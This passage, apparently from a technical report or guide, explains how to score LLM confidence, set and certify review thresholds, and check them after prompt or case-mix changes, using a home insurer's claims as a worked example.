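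Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this by measuring disagreement in meaning. The software groups the answers so that those in a group imply one another, then calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose that six of ten reasons describe a slow leak, three a sudden burst and one damage from before the policy began. H is then about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten described a slow leak, however differently they put it, and about 2.30 if all ten meant different things. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, false answers that are arbitrary and so tend to vary between runs. They describe these as only a subset of hallucinations. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nonetheless recommends semantic entropy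 as a safety gate for clinical work.

The extra runs don't always produce a better score. In one test on mathematics problems, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* rated from 0 to 1 how well different scores identified the problems Qwen3-4B could solve. Agreement among five answers was rated 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, while the lowest token probability in a single answer was rated 0.76.

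A second model can answer the same question independently or judge the first model's answer. This helps only with errors that the two models don't share. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that the questions on which models hallucinated overlapped by 61.6% for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet and by 65.8% for two DeepSeek models. GPT-5's hallucinations were more distinct.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes too. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases. Given how often each model chose each option, they would match by chance about 38% of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports much less overlap on open questions about science and trivia. When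 Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer to a question in every run, Llama3.1-70B did the same only 9.6% of the time.

The difference probably comes largely from the number of possible wrong answers. A claim has only two verdicts, so if both models get it wrong, they must agree. The insurer would learn more by also comparing the reasons and documents the two models cite.

An operator that runs an open model on its own servers can train a probe, a simple classifier that recognises wrong answers from the model's internal values. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this with three models of eight to nine billion parameters on FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for P(True) and 0.61 to 0.71 for the best token-probability score. A probe on an untrained network reached 0.625 from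 surface features of the text alone, so part of the probe's performance does not come from anything the model has learned.

When Wang sent the lowest-scoring fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers to review, that fifth contained 37% of the errors using P(True) and 45% using the probe. Accuracy would rise from 69.9% on all questions to about 76% on the remaining four-fifths with P(True), and 79% with the probe. But when a probe trained on one set of financial questions was used on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it often did worse than the simpler scores. An insurer would probably need to train its own probe on claims with known outcomes.

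### Errors that every run repeats

An agreement score cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If the model misreads the same phrase in the plumber's report on each run, ten runs produce ten refusals and a score of 1.0.

Tan and colleagues call these self-consistent errors. They took each model's most likely answer, generated 15 more at random, and looked for wrong answers whose meaning stayed the same throughout. They then tested how well different scores distinguished right answers from these errors and from errors that varied between runs. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions.

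| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Internal probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Internal probes on the model and a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among the scores that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary and the worst at detecting errors that repeat. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because a repeated error has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value, so no right answer can look more certain. The other scores also did worse on repeated errors, which is more informative because the definition doesn't require it.

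Larger models don't solve the problem. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors, but about the same number of repeated errors or slightly more.

Models often repeat the same error on hard questions. Among Wang's FinQA answers that all eight further runs matched, 15% to 23% were wrong, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, 19% of all answers were unanimous errors and another 11% were errors that varied between runs, so nearly two-thirds of its errors had a perfect agreement score. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate overall, but only about one in eight of its errors was unanimous.

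The other low-compute scores did little to catch the unanimous errors. Reviewing a random fifth of answers would catch about 20% of them. Ranking the answers by P(True), alone or combined with token probabilities, caught 7% to 25%, and the probes caught 26% to 40%.

Ding found a higher rate in a commercial model. In this study, 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers, running each question 50 times. On GPQA, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's runs gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding later repeated part of the test with fixed versions and again found gpt-4.1 more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate.

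A smaller check tested newer models ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of the runs agreed, the majority answer was wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The insurer shouldn't expect the same rates, because Anthropic has since released more capable models and these questions are much harder than most insurance claims, but the results show that a model can often be wrong even when nearly all its runs agree.

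Reasoning makes a model's errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match, using two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks. Switching reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. The average share of questions that the models answered correctly in fewer than half of their runs fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. An insurer that switched reasoning on would probably get fewer wrong verdicts, but checking whether repeated runs agree would catch a smaller share of them.

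Changing the prompt between runs can expose some repeated errors. When Ding shuffled the order of the options in 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases. Much of its apparent certainty had depended on the order of the options. The insurer could swap the order of "pay" and "refuse" in its instructions and see whether the verdict changes.

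Other errors recur however the prompt is worded. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls them persistent and attributes them to false or partial knowledge from the training data. Measuring uncertainty cannot reveal them, so detecting them requires checking the answer against outside facts. For the burst-pipe claim, the plumber's report provides those facts.

### Do models act on their own confidence?

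An operator could skip the separate score and tell the model to decline when it is unsure. This would work only if the model had a useful internal measure of confidence and applied the operator's threshold to it.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the first requirement in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured confidence as the token probability of each answer, adjusted to match accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence.

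To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers first compared cases in which another model, Gemma 3 27B, was more and less confident, and found the pattern of internal values that separated them. They then changed those values while the model processed 500 questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without interference. Adding the high-confidence pattern cut this to 7.0%, and adding the low-confidence pattern raised it to 66.5%. This is good evidence that an internal confidence signal drives abstention.

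That signal does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. When Gemma went from answering about a third of the questions to answering 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. It had evidently been declining many questions it could have answered correctly.

GPT-4o also lost more right answers than wrong ones when it was allowed to abstain. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it declined 56.6% of them, and accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 34 fewer right answers and 23 fewer wrong ones. The instructions encouraged caution with a false warning that some questions might have no right answer. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so software that applied a threshold to them would probably have done better than the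 model at choosing which questions to answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also stated a confidence threshold in the prompt and varied it from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not switch from answering to abstaining at the stated threshold. According to a statistical model fitted to its behaviour, when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of about 46%. If it had followed the instruction, it would have answered at any threshold below 80%.

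Changing the confidence threshold stated in the prompt had little effect on how often small open models abstained. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with three to eight billion parameters on short factual questions. The prompt stated a form of the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when Moon raised t from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

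Without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless their confidence changed. Moon also told the models the probability that a given answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037.

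Varying the threshold is a better test of whether the model is applying it than a jump in abstention from 20% to 91%. If the insurer raises the number in its prompt from 0.75 to 0.90 and the same claims still go through, the number is having no effect.

Moon had more success when software, rather than the prompt, applied the threshold. The models answered every question, and the software then compared the threshold with P(True), which had been adjusted using labelled questions. At a threshold of 0.5, 46% of the answers passed and 71% of those were right; at 0.75, 17% passed and 82% of those were right; at 0.9, 4% passed and 89% of those were right. Wu and colleagues' training experiments suggested a similar conclusion.

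The adjustment did not always carry over to other questions. Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had declined them all. With the adjustment fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was cautious, and it scored better than the prompt with the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 and about the same at 0.75.

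## Where should the threshold be set?

A round threshold like the insurer's 0.90 can let through very different error rates. When Khan and Misri applied a threshold of 0.9 to Laya's original scores, 34.0% of the answers passed and 16.0% of those were wrong. After they corrected the scores for each type of question, 29.0% passed and 5.8% of those were wrong. An operator can choose a threshold more carefully by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents, or by fixing the highest acceptable error rate and testing which thresholds meet it.

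### The cost of a review and the loss it prevents

The first approach goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the rule that a system should decline a case when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of declining. If p is the probability that the answer is right, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of a review, the system should decline when (1 − p)L exceeds c.

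A fixed cost leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. To include them, the operator needs two more numbers: the catch rate d, which is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and the rate of harmful reversals h, which is the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The expected costs of the two routes are then

automatic: (1 − p)L

review: c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + phL

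The second line adds up the reviewer's time, the errors that the reviewer misses and the errors that the reviewer introduces. Acting automatically is at least as cheap when

(1 − p)dL ≤ c + phL

The left side is the loss that a review would prevent, and the right side is what the review would cost, including the new errors. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ (d − c/L) / (d + h)

Suppose a review costs the insurer €8 and a wrong decision costs €400 on average, so c/L is 0.02. The threshold then depends on the claims handlers.

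| Handlers | Catch rate d | Harmful reversals h | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Miss some errors | 0.6 | 0 | 0.967 |
| Miss some errors and introduce others | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.935 |
| Miss most errors and introduce others | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.875 |

The threshold falls as the handlers get worse, because a review that prevents fewer errors is worth less. For a claim with a 95% chance of a right answer, automatic handling costs €20 on average (5% of €400). Review by a perfect handler costs €8. Review by the handler in the third row costs €23.60, made up of €8 for the time, €8 for missed errors and €7.60 for harmful reversals. The insurer therefore saves €3.60 by skipping that review.

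Lowering the threshold doesn't make the automatic decision safer. The customer still faces a 5% chance of a wrong decision, and the insurer still expects to lose €20, though a perfect handler would cut that cost to €8. The formula only compares deciding automatically with sending the claim to review, and both options can be bad. If the threshold is low because review is weak, the insurer may do better to improve the review or the model, or to stop using the model for that type of claim. A perfect review of this claim would be worth up to €20, two and a half times what the insurer now spends on a review.

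The formula can also be used to find how much a wrong decision would have to cost to justify an existing threshold. The insurer's handlers corrected 40 of the 60 wrong answers in their queue and reversed no right ones, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.97. A threshold of 0.90 would be right only if a wrong decision cost about €120.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead describes the reviewer by r, the share of reviewed items that are still wrong afterwards. Under its rule, review is worthwhile when p is below 1 − r − c/L. With r at 3%, the insurer's threshold would be 0.95. A fixed r suits a handler who decides each claim afresh, but the catch rate and reversal rate are better for one who starts from the model's draft, because the result then depends on whether the draft was right. The rates in either version can change. *Learning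 to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives a rule in which the expert's reliability changes over time, so the operator has to keep measuring it.

All these rules also assume that p is a real probability. If the insurer's scores are 0.02 too high, a threshold of 0.98 lets through claims with only a 96% chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that the expected cost rises with the size of such a constant bias, whether the scores are too high or too low.

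### Different losses need different thresholds

A single threshold requires the same confidence for a €60 claim for a broken window as for a €2,400 claim for a kitchen floor. If a wrong decision loses the full amount claimed and the handlers make no mistakes, the threshold should be 0.867 for the window and 0.997 for the floor.

Refusals and payments may also need different thresholds. Suppose a wrong refusal costs €800, because the customer is left with a ruined floor and has to fight the decision, and a wrong payment costs €200. If handlers make no mistakes, the threshold should be 0.99 for refusals and 0.96 for payments.

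In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested such a rule on a model that predicts whether a stretch of the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of safe water should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of warm water only when that chance exceeds 33.3%.

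A more elaborate estimate of the chance of error, which combined six groups of signals, ranked errors slightly better than the model's plain confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But over 1,208 test days, its daily cost was higher, at 0.567 times the cost of one review against 0.416, and it sent 44.0% of days to review instead of 31.0%. The 1% cutoff required the estimate to be accurate for very rare errors, and it had learned from only 1,195 examples. When errors are expensive, the best confidence threshold is close to 1, where an operator has the fewest mistakes to learn from.

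Models differ widely in when they ask a person to decide, so putting the costs in the prompt and leaving that choice to the model may not suit an operator. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals. Each prompt included a fact with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a high credit score got a loan. The estimated accuracy at which a model handed over half of its cases ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two models, so those two would tend to hand over most cases even if the stated accuracy were perfect.

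They then told some models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as a review, which makes 75% the right threshold. GPT-5-mini chose the cheaper action in 75.8% of cases, up from 64.7%, while Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 62.0% to 63.9%. When the models also reasoned at greater length, they reached 87.1% and 78.8%, respectively. Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation brought it to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Software can apply the threshold without such training, as it did in Moon's tests.

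### Fixing a risk budget instead

Reviews and errors are sometimes measured in different units, such as minutes of a doctor's time and harm to a patient's health. Franc and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't require weighing one against the other. The operator fixes a risk budget, the highest selective risk it will accept, and looks for the threshold that gives the most coverage within that budget. They prove that when the probabilities are fully known, this approach and Chow's lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases below some level of risk and declines those above it.

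An error budget and the cost rule can give very different thresholds, because the budget limits only the average error rate across automatic claims. In the insurer's week, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would add 100 automatic claims, 20 of them wrong. Selective risk would rise from 2.5% to 4.4%, still within a budget of 5%. But sending those 100 claims to handlers would cost €800 and, if handlers catch two-thirds of the errors, prevent about 13 errors that would together cost more than €5,000. The insurer should therefore treat the budget as an upper limit and use the cost rule to decide how far below it to stay.

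A third approach starts from the handlers' capacity. If they can review 200 claims a week, the insurer can set the threshold so that about 200 a week fall below it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a fixed rate when nobody can put a precise cost on a review but the rate of review is the bottleneck, and notes that Chow had also solved this version in 1957. Reviewing the lowest-scoring claims may not be the best use of that capacity, because reviewing a doubtful €60 claim may save less than reviewing a fairly certain €2,400 one. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for ranking cases by how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would do, how much a reviewer can do about it and what the review costs.

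### Certifying a threshold

An operator cannot observe the true selective risk, only the errors in a sample. The simplest method is to pick the lowest threshold at which the sample meets the budget. Khan and Misri tried this with a target error rate of 10%, choosing thresholds on four-fifths of their data and testing them on the rest. Across ten different splits of the data, a single threshold for all the corrected scores never met the target, and separate thresholds for each type of question met it four times.

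*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found much the same for three decision systems that handle requests in many languages. Thresholds that met a 5% target on one part of the data missed it on another part in roughly half of the cases or more. This happens because choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target often means choosing one where the sample happened to contain few errors.

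A safer method allows for the chance that a sample contains unusually few errors. The operator draws a random sample of cases with known right answers, counts the m cases that pass the threshold and the k wrong answers among them, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate. At 95% confidence, this bound is the error rate at which a sample of m cases would contain k or fewer errors only 5% of the time. If the bound is within the error budget, the operator can certify the threshold.

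With no errors, the calculation is the same as for reference sets. If the true error rate equals the budget α, the operator needs enough passing cases to bring (1 − α)ᵐ down to 5%:

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

The table gives the result, along with the larger numbers needed if the sample contains one or two errors.

| Risk budget | Passing cases needed, no errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
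| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Only claims that pass the threshold count toward the sample, so at 80% coverage the insurer would have to label about 374 random claims to get 299. It cannot use the claims that handlers have already reviewed, because those fell below the threshold, so someone has to check a random sample of the claims that would otherwise go through unread.

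The smallest samples work only if the system's error rate is far below its budget. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half of a 1% budget, 299 passing claims have only a 22% chance of containing no errors, so the insurer would fail to certify an acceptable threshold about four times out of five.

In the insurer's ordinary week, 20 of 800 passing claims were wrong. The observed rate is 2.5%, but the upper bound is about 3.6%, so a week of fully labelled claims would support a budget of 4% but not 3%. If the observed rate stayed at 2.5%, certifying 3% would take more than 3,000 passing claims, or about four weeks. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which uses these bounds to decide when software may silence an alarm in intensive care, distinguishes cases where only the upper bound exceeds the budget from those where the observed risk already does. More labels may let the insurer certify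 3%, but they probably won't help with 2%, which calls for a higher threshold, a better score or a better model.

### Why trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee

The 5% chance of a false certification applies to one threshold, chosen in advance. Suppose the insurer tests 20 thresholds that all slightly exceed the budget. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be

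1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The actual chance is lower because the tests share most of their claims, but it can still be well above 5%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. Each test assumes that a threshold would exceed the error budget and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. The paper describes two main ways to keep the overall chance of a false certification at 5%.

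The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at the 0.25% level. By a formula from *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), a 1% budget then requires 597 passing cases without an error instead of 299. With 100 thresholds, it requires 757.

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need to divide the 5%. The operator sets an order before seeing the labels, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Because of this stopping rule, a false certification can happen only if the test passes the first threshold in the order that truly exceeds the budget, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

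*Learn then Test* reports that fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more than Bonferroni in its experiments. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Bonferroni also certified far fewer thresholds than fixed-sequence testing when given 500 labelled cases, succeeding for only 23%, 19% and 0.6% of the combinations of language and data tried for the three systems.

The ICU alarm researchers nevertheless chose Bonferroni, because their sequence would have started with a threshold so strict that it silenced no alarms. With no silenced alarms to count, the upper bound is 100%, so the first test fails and the procedure ends. This happened in 15 of 18 runs with a 5% budget. The insurer could avoid the problem by starting at a threshold that a few hundred claims should pass, judging by earlier weeks.

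Certifying a threshold also reduces the share of requests a system can handle. With 500 labels, gpt-6-luna, one of the multilingual systems, handled 24% of English requests at a certified threshold, compared with 59% at a fixed threshold of 0.9. With certification, it handled an average of 6% of requests in the other languages. Part of the difference comes from thresholds that may have been acceptable but couldn't be certified with the available evidence.

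### Average risk is a weaker promise

Researchers use two kinds of guarantee that are easy to confuse. *Learn then Test* provides the stricter one:

Pr(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here R is the true risk at the chosen threshold and δ is the accepted chance of failure, such as 5%. If many insurers each drew their own sample and followed the procedure, at most 5% would choose a threshold whose true risk exceeds the budget.

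Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, control only the average:

E[loss on the next case] ≤ α

This average runs over all the samples an operator might have drawn. Some samples make the threshold too loose and others make it too strict, and the guarantee holds as long as they balance out. In one of the paper's experiments, software marked growths in images of the gut, with a 10% budget for missed pixels. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average risk was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the divisions exceeded the budget, though part of the spread comes from the limited number of test images. An insurer sets its threshold from a single sample, so the stricter guarantee suits it better.

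Later work sometimes confuses the two kinds of guarantee. Salem and colleagues credit conformal risk control with a Clopper-Pearson bound that holds with high probability, but the original paper uses a different procedure and distinguishes its guarantee from high-probability ones. Salem and colleagues' method also picks the loosest passing threshold from 100 candidates, with a Bonferroni correction that accounts for the number of groups of cases but not the number of candidates. An operator who reads that a system "controls risk at 5%" should therefore ask which guarantee is meant and how many thresholds the developers tried.

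Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, but selective risk can rise. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 800 automatic claims score above 0.99, and 5 of those are wrong because the model misreads the same phrase in each. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 would then double selective risk from 2.5% to 5%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that with such losses its procedure can exceed the budget by almost any amount. One repair replaces each loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold, which keeps the guarantee but can be very cautious. Another smooths the average loss, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large samples, according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026).

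The insurer could instead control the share of all claims that are both automatic and wrong. Raising the threshold never increases this share. The procedure in effect adds one imaginary wrong claim to the sample, so 20 such errors in 1,000 claims would meet a budget of 2.1%. But a useless system can also meet this budget. If only 40 of the 1,000 claims passed the threshold and 20 of them were wrong, the share would still be 2%, although half of the automatic decisions were wrong.

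### What the guarantee assumes

*ShiftGuard* (2026) sets out two conditions for a high-probability guarantee. The labelled and future cases must be independent draws from one population, and the operator must fix the model, the scores and the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. The first condition fails when the incoming claims or the system change after certification. An insurer breaks the second if it sees the results, rewords the prompt and tests again on the same claims.

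Claims may not be independent even in a stable week. After a hailstorm, 60 claims might each include a report from the same roofer, in the same wording. The model will get all 60 right or all 60 wrong, depending on whether it reads that wording correctly. Those claims provide much less evidence than 60 unrelated ones, so the bound will be too optimistic.

The labels also have to be right. If experienced handlers misjudge one claim in 200, a sample of 2,995 claims would contain about 15 wrong labels, too many to show whether errors stay within a budget of 0.1%.

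A guarantee on the error rate across all claims may not hold for each type of claim. Suppose 40 of the 800 automatic claims concern burst pipes, and 10 of the 20 errors are among them. Selective risk is then 2.5% overall but 25% for burst pipes. Salem and colleagues certify thresholds separately for groups of cases, leaving out any group with fewer than 30 labelled cases because it could not pass their tests. In their two main comparisons, the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points as a result. To certify a threshold for burst pipes, the insurer would have to label many more of these claims than it receives in an ordinary week.

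### Losses that have no agreed price

The value of L in the cost rule depends on whose losses the operator counts. If few customers appeal, a wrong refusal might cost the insurer itself only €40. If the insurer counted only that loss, the threshold with perfect handlers would be 0.80 instead of 0.98, even though customers would lose as much as before.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that L should include the damage to everyone affected. They divide failures into two classes. Failures that can be given a defensible price, such as wasted staff time, go into the cost calculation. Failures that can't, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive data, each get a maximum probability that applies regardless of savings. The operator then chooses the best-value system among those that stay within these limits. Harm to people who did not accept the risk belongs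 in the second class by default.

This avoids a false price, but someone still has to choose the limits. Abbas and colleagues point out that the operator benefits from loose limits and low losses, so it should not set them alone. They suggest a role for regulators, independent auditors and the people who bear the risk, and want operators to publish the numbers and the reasons for them. They also want each limit to hold for every affected group. They propose a framework but report no experiment, so they offer no evidence on how well operators would follow it.

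A limit on a severe harm may also be impossible to verify. Suppose a wrong refusal would leave a family without a habitable home, and the insurer values that harm at €40,000. With an €8 review by a perfect handler, the threshold is 0.9998. To show with 95% confidence that claims above the threshold are decided wrongly less than 0.02% of the time, the insurer would need about 15,000 such claims without an error. It will never see that many claims of this kind.

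### Decisions that go to a person whatever the score

For such claims the insurer can ignore the score and require a review. Abbas and colleagues describe a customer service assistant that can draft an explanation of a refund but needs a separate check before issuing the refund. They recommend very low limits for irreversible actions, and that medical assistants escalate to a clinician. Allianz's Project Nemo requires a review of every payout.

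The home insurer might require a review for every refusal above €10,000, every accusation of fraud and every claim involving an uninhabitable home. Software should apply these rules before it checks the score and use facts that do not depend on the model's interpretation of the file, such as the amount on the claim form. Otherwise the model could misread a claim and also exempt it from review.

Mandatory review reduces errors only if the reviewer is accurate enough. As L grows, the cost of the handler's time matters less and the threshold approaches d/(d + h). With a catch rate (d) of 0.6 and a harmful reversal rate (h) of 0.02, that limit is 0.968. Above this score, the handler would introduce more errors than they correct, however much is at stake. Similarly, Yu and colleagues prove that reviewing a whole queue raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the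 cases in that queue. In their river test, the reviewer had to be about 93% accurate to break even.

High stakes therefore justify making review better as well as compulsory. When an error costs €40,000, the insurer can afford to spend far more than €8 per claim on review. It could have one handler decide from the original documents without seeing the model's output, and a second examine the file whenever the first handler's decision differs from that output.

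## Does a threshold survive a change?

A threshold that meets its risk budget today can exceed it after a change of prompt, model or cases, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a new version of the insurer's model gives the same verdicts as the old one but with higher confidence, so the 100 claims that used to score between 0.80 and 0.90 now score above 0.90. The threshold of 0.90 then lets through 900 claims instead of 800, including 40 wrong answers instead of 20. Selective risk rises from 2.5% to 4.4%, although the model still gets 92% of claims right. The insurer would miss this if it used a reference set only to compare verdicts.

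Raising the threshold would fix the problem in this example, because the scores still rank the claims in the same order. If the new version also gave high scores to different wrong answers, the risk-coverage curve would change, and there might be no threshold that automates 80% of claims at a risk of 2.5%.

### A new prompt

Salem and colleagues tested how a confidence threshold fitted on one prompt performs on others. They used three open models with four to eight billion parameters and a set of four-option school science questions. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen option. For each model, they fitted a threshold on an ordinary prompt with a risk budget of 10%, then applied it to a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning steps and to one that used formal academic wording.

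| Model | Prompt | Coverage, old threshold | Risk, old threshold | Coverage, refitted | Risk, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 86.9% | 7.3% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | 67.4% | 20.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Formal | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 72.9% | 7.7% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 52.5% | 4.3% | 64.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formal | 81.2% | 9.9% | 76.0% | 7.4% |
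| Gemma-3-4B | Ordinary | 52.1% | 7.3% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | Reasoning | 35.4% | 4.8% | 46.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Formal | 50.4% | 6.2% | 59.9% | 7.3% |

With the reasoning prompt, Qwen's old threshold allowed twice the accepted risk. Refitting the threshold lowered the risk to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. Per 100 questions, the new threshold withheld about 31 more answers, about 11 of them wrong. The formal wording did almost no harm to Qwen's results but raised Llama's risk to about the accepted limit.

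According to Salem and colleagues, the reasoning prompt made Qwen less certain by spreading its probability over more options, so a threshold fitted on more confident answers no longer suited it. This explains the lower coverage but not the higher risk. If the prompt had only made every answer less certain, fewer would have passed the threshold, but those would have been the ones with the highest confidence, and their error rate should have fallen.

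Instead, the old threshold let through more wrong answers with the reasoning prompt, about 13.7 per 100 questions (20.3% of 67.4), compared with about 6.3 with the ordinary prompt (7.3% of 86.9). Qwen got only about 12.6 of every 100 questions wrong in total with the ordinary prompt, so its accuracy must have fallen by at least a point or so. If it had fallen no further, every error would have scored above the threshold and the least confident third of the answers would all have been right, which is implausible. The reasoning prompt therefore probably made Qwen considerably less accurate, and it may also have made the score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

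Results from the other two models support this reading. Their coverage fell about as much as Qwen's, but their risk fell too, which Salem and colleagues attribute to better accuracy with reasoning. An operator who monitored only coverage would have seen a drop of 17 to 20 percentage points in all three cases, and could not have told that the error rate of the automatic answers had nearly tripled for Qwen while falling for the other two.

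These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how far a leading model's risk would move on insurance claims. They do show that the same edit can raise risk in one model and lower it in another. If the insurer adds "explain your reasoning first" to its prompt, it can't assume that risk at the old threshold will stay the same or fall.

### A new mix of cases

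A threshold can fail even when the model and the prompt stay the same. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 1,000 weekly claims concern roofs, and the model is worse at these. After a hailstorm, 600 of the 1,000 are roof claims.

| Week | Type of claim | Claims | Automatic | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Roof | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Ordinary | Other | 800 | 700 | 10 |
| After the hailstorm | Roof | 600 | 300 | 30 |
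| After the hailstorm | Other | 400 | 350 | 5 |

The system treats each type of claim as before, but selective risk rises from 2.5% (20 of 800) to 5.4% (35 of 650), and the handlers' queue grows from 200 claims to 350.

Salem and colleagues created a similar shift by fitting a single threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then applying it to a set in which half the questions were hard. Across 500 random splits of the data, risk exceeded the 10% budget in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma, compared with 9% to 11% without the shift. The overruns were mostly modest. Qwen's risk averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

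The experiment was partly circular because it defined hard questions as those on which the model had low confidence, and the threshold used the same confidence score. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated it using a different model's scores to define difficulty. The single threshold still exceeded the budget in 31% of trials for Qwen, 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma, so the circular definition does not fully explain the problem.

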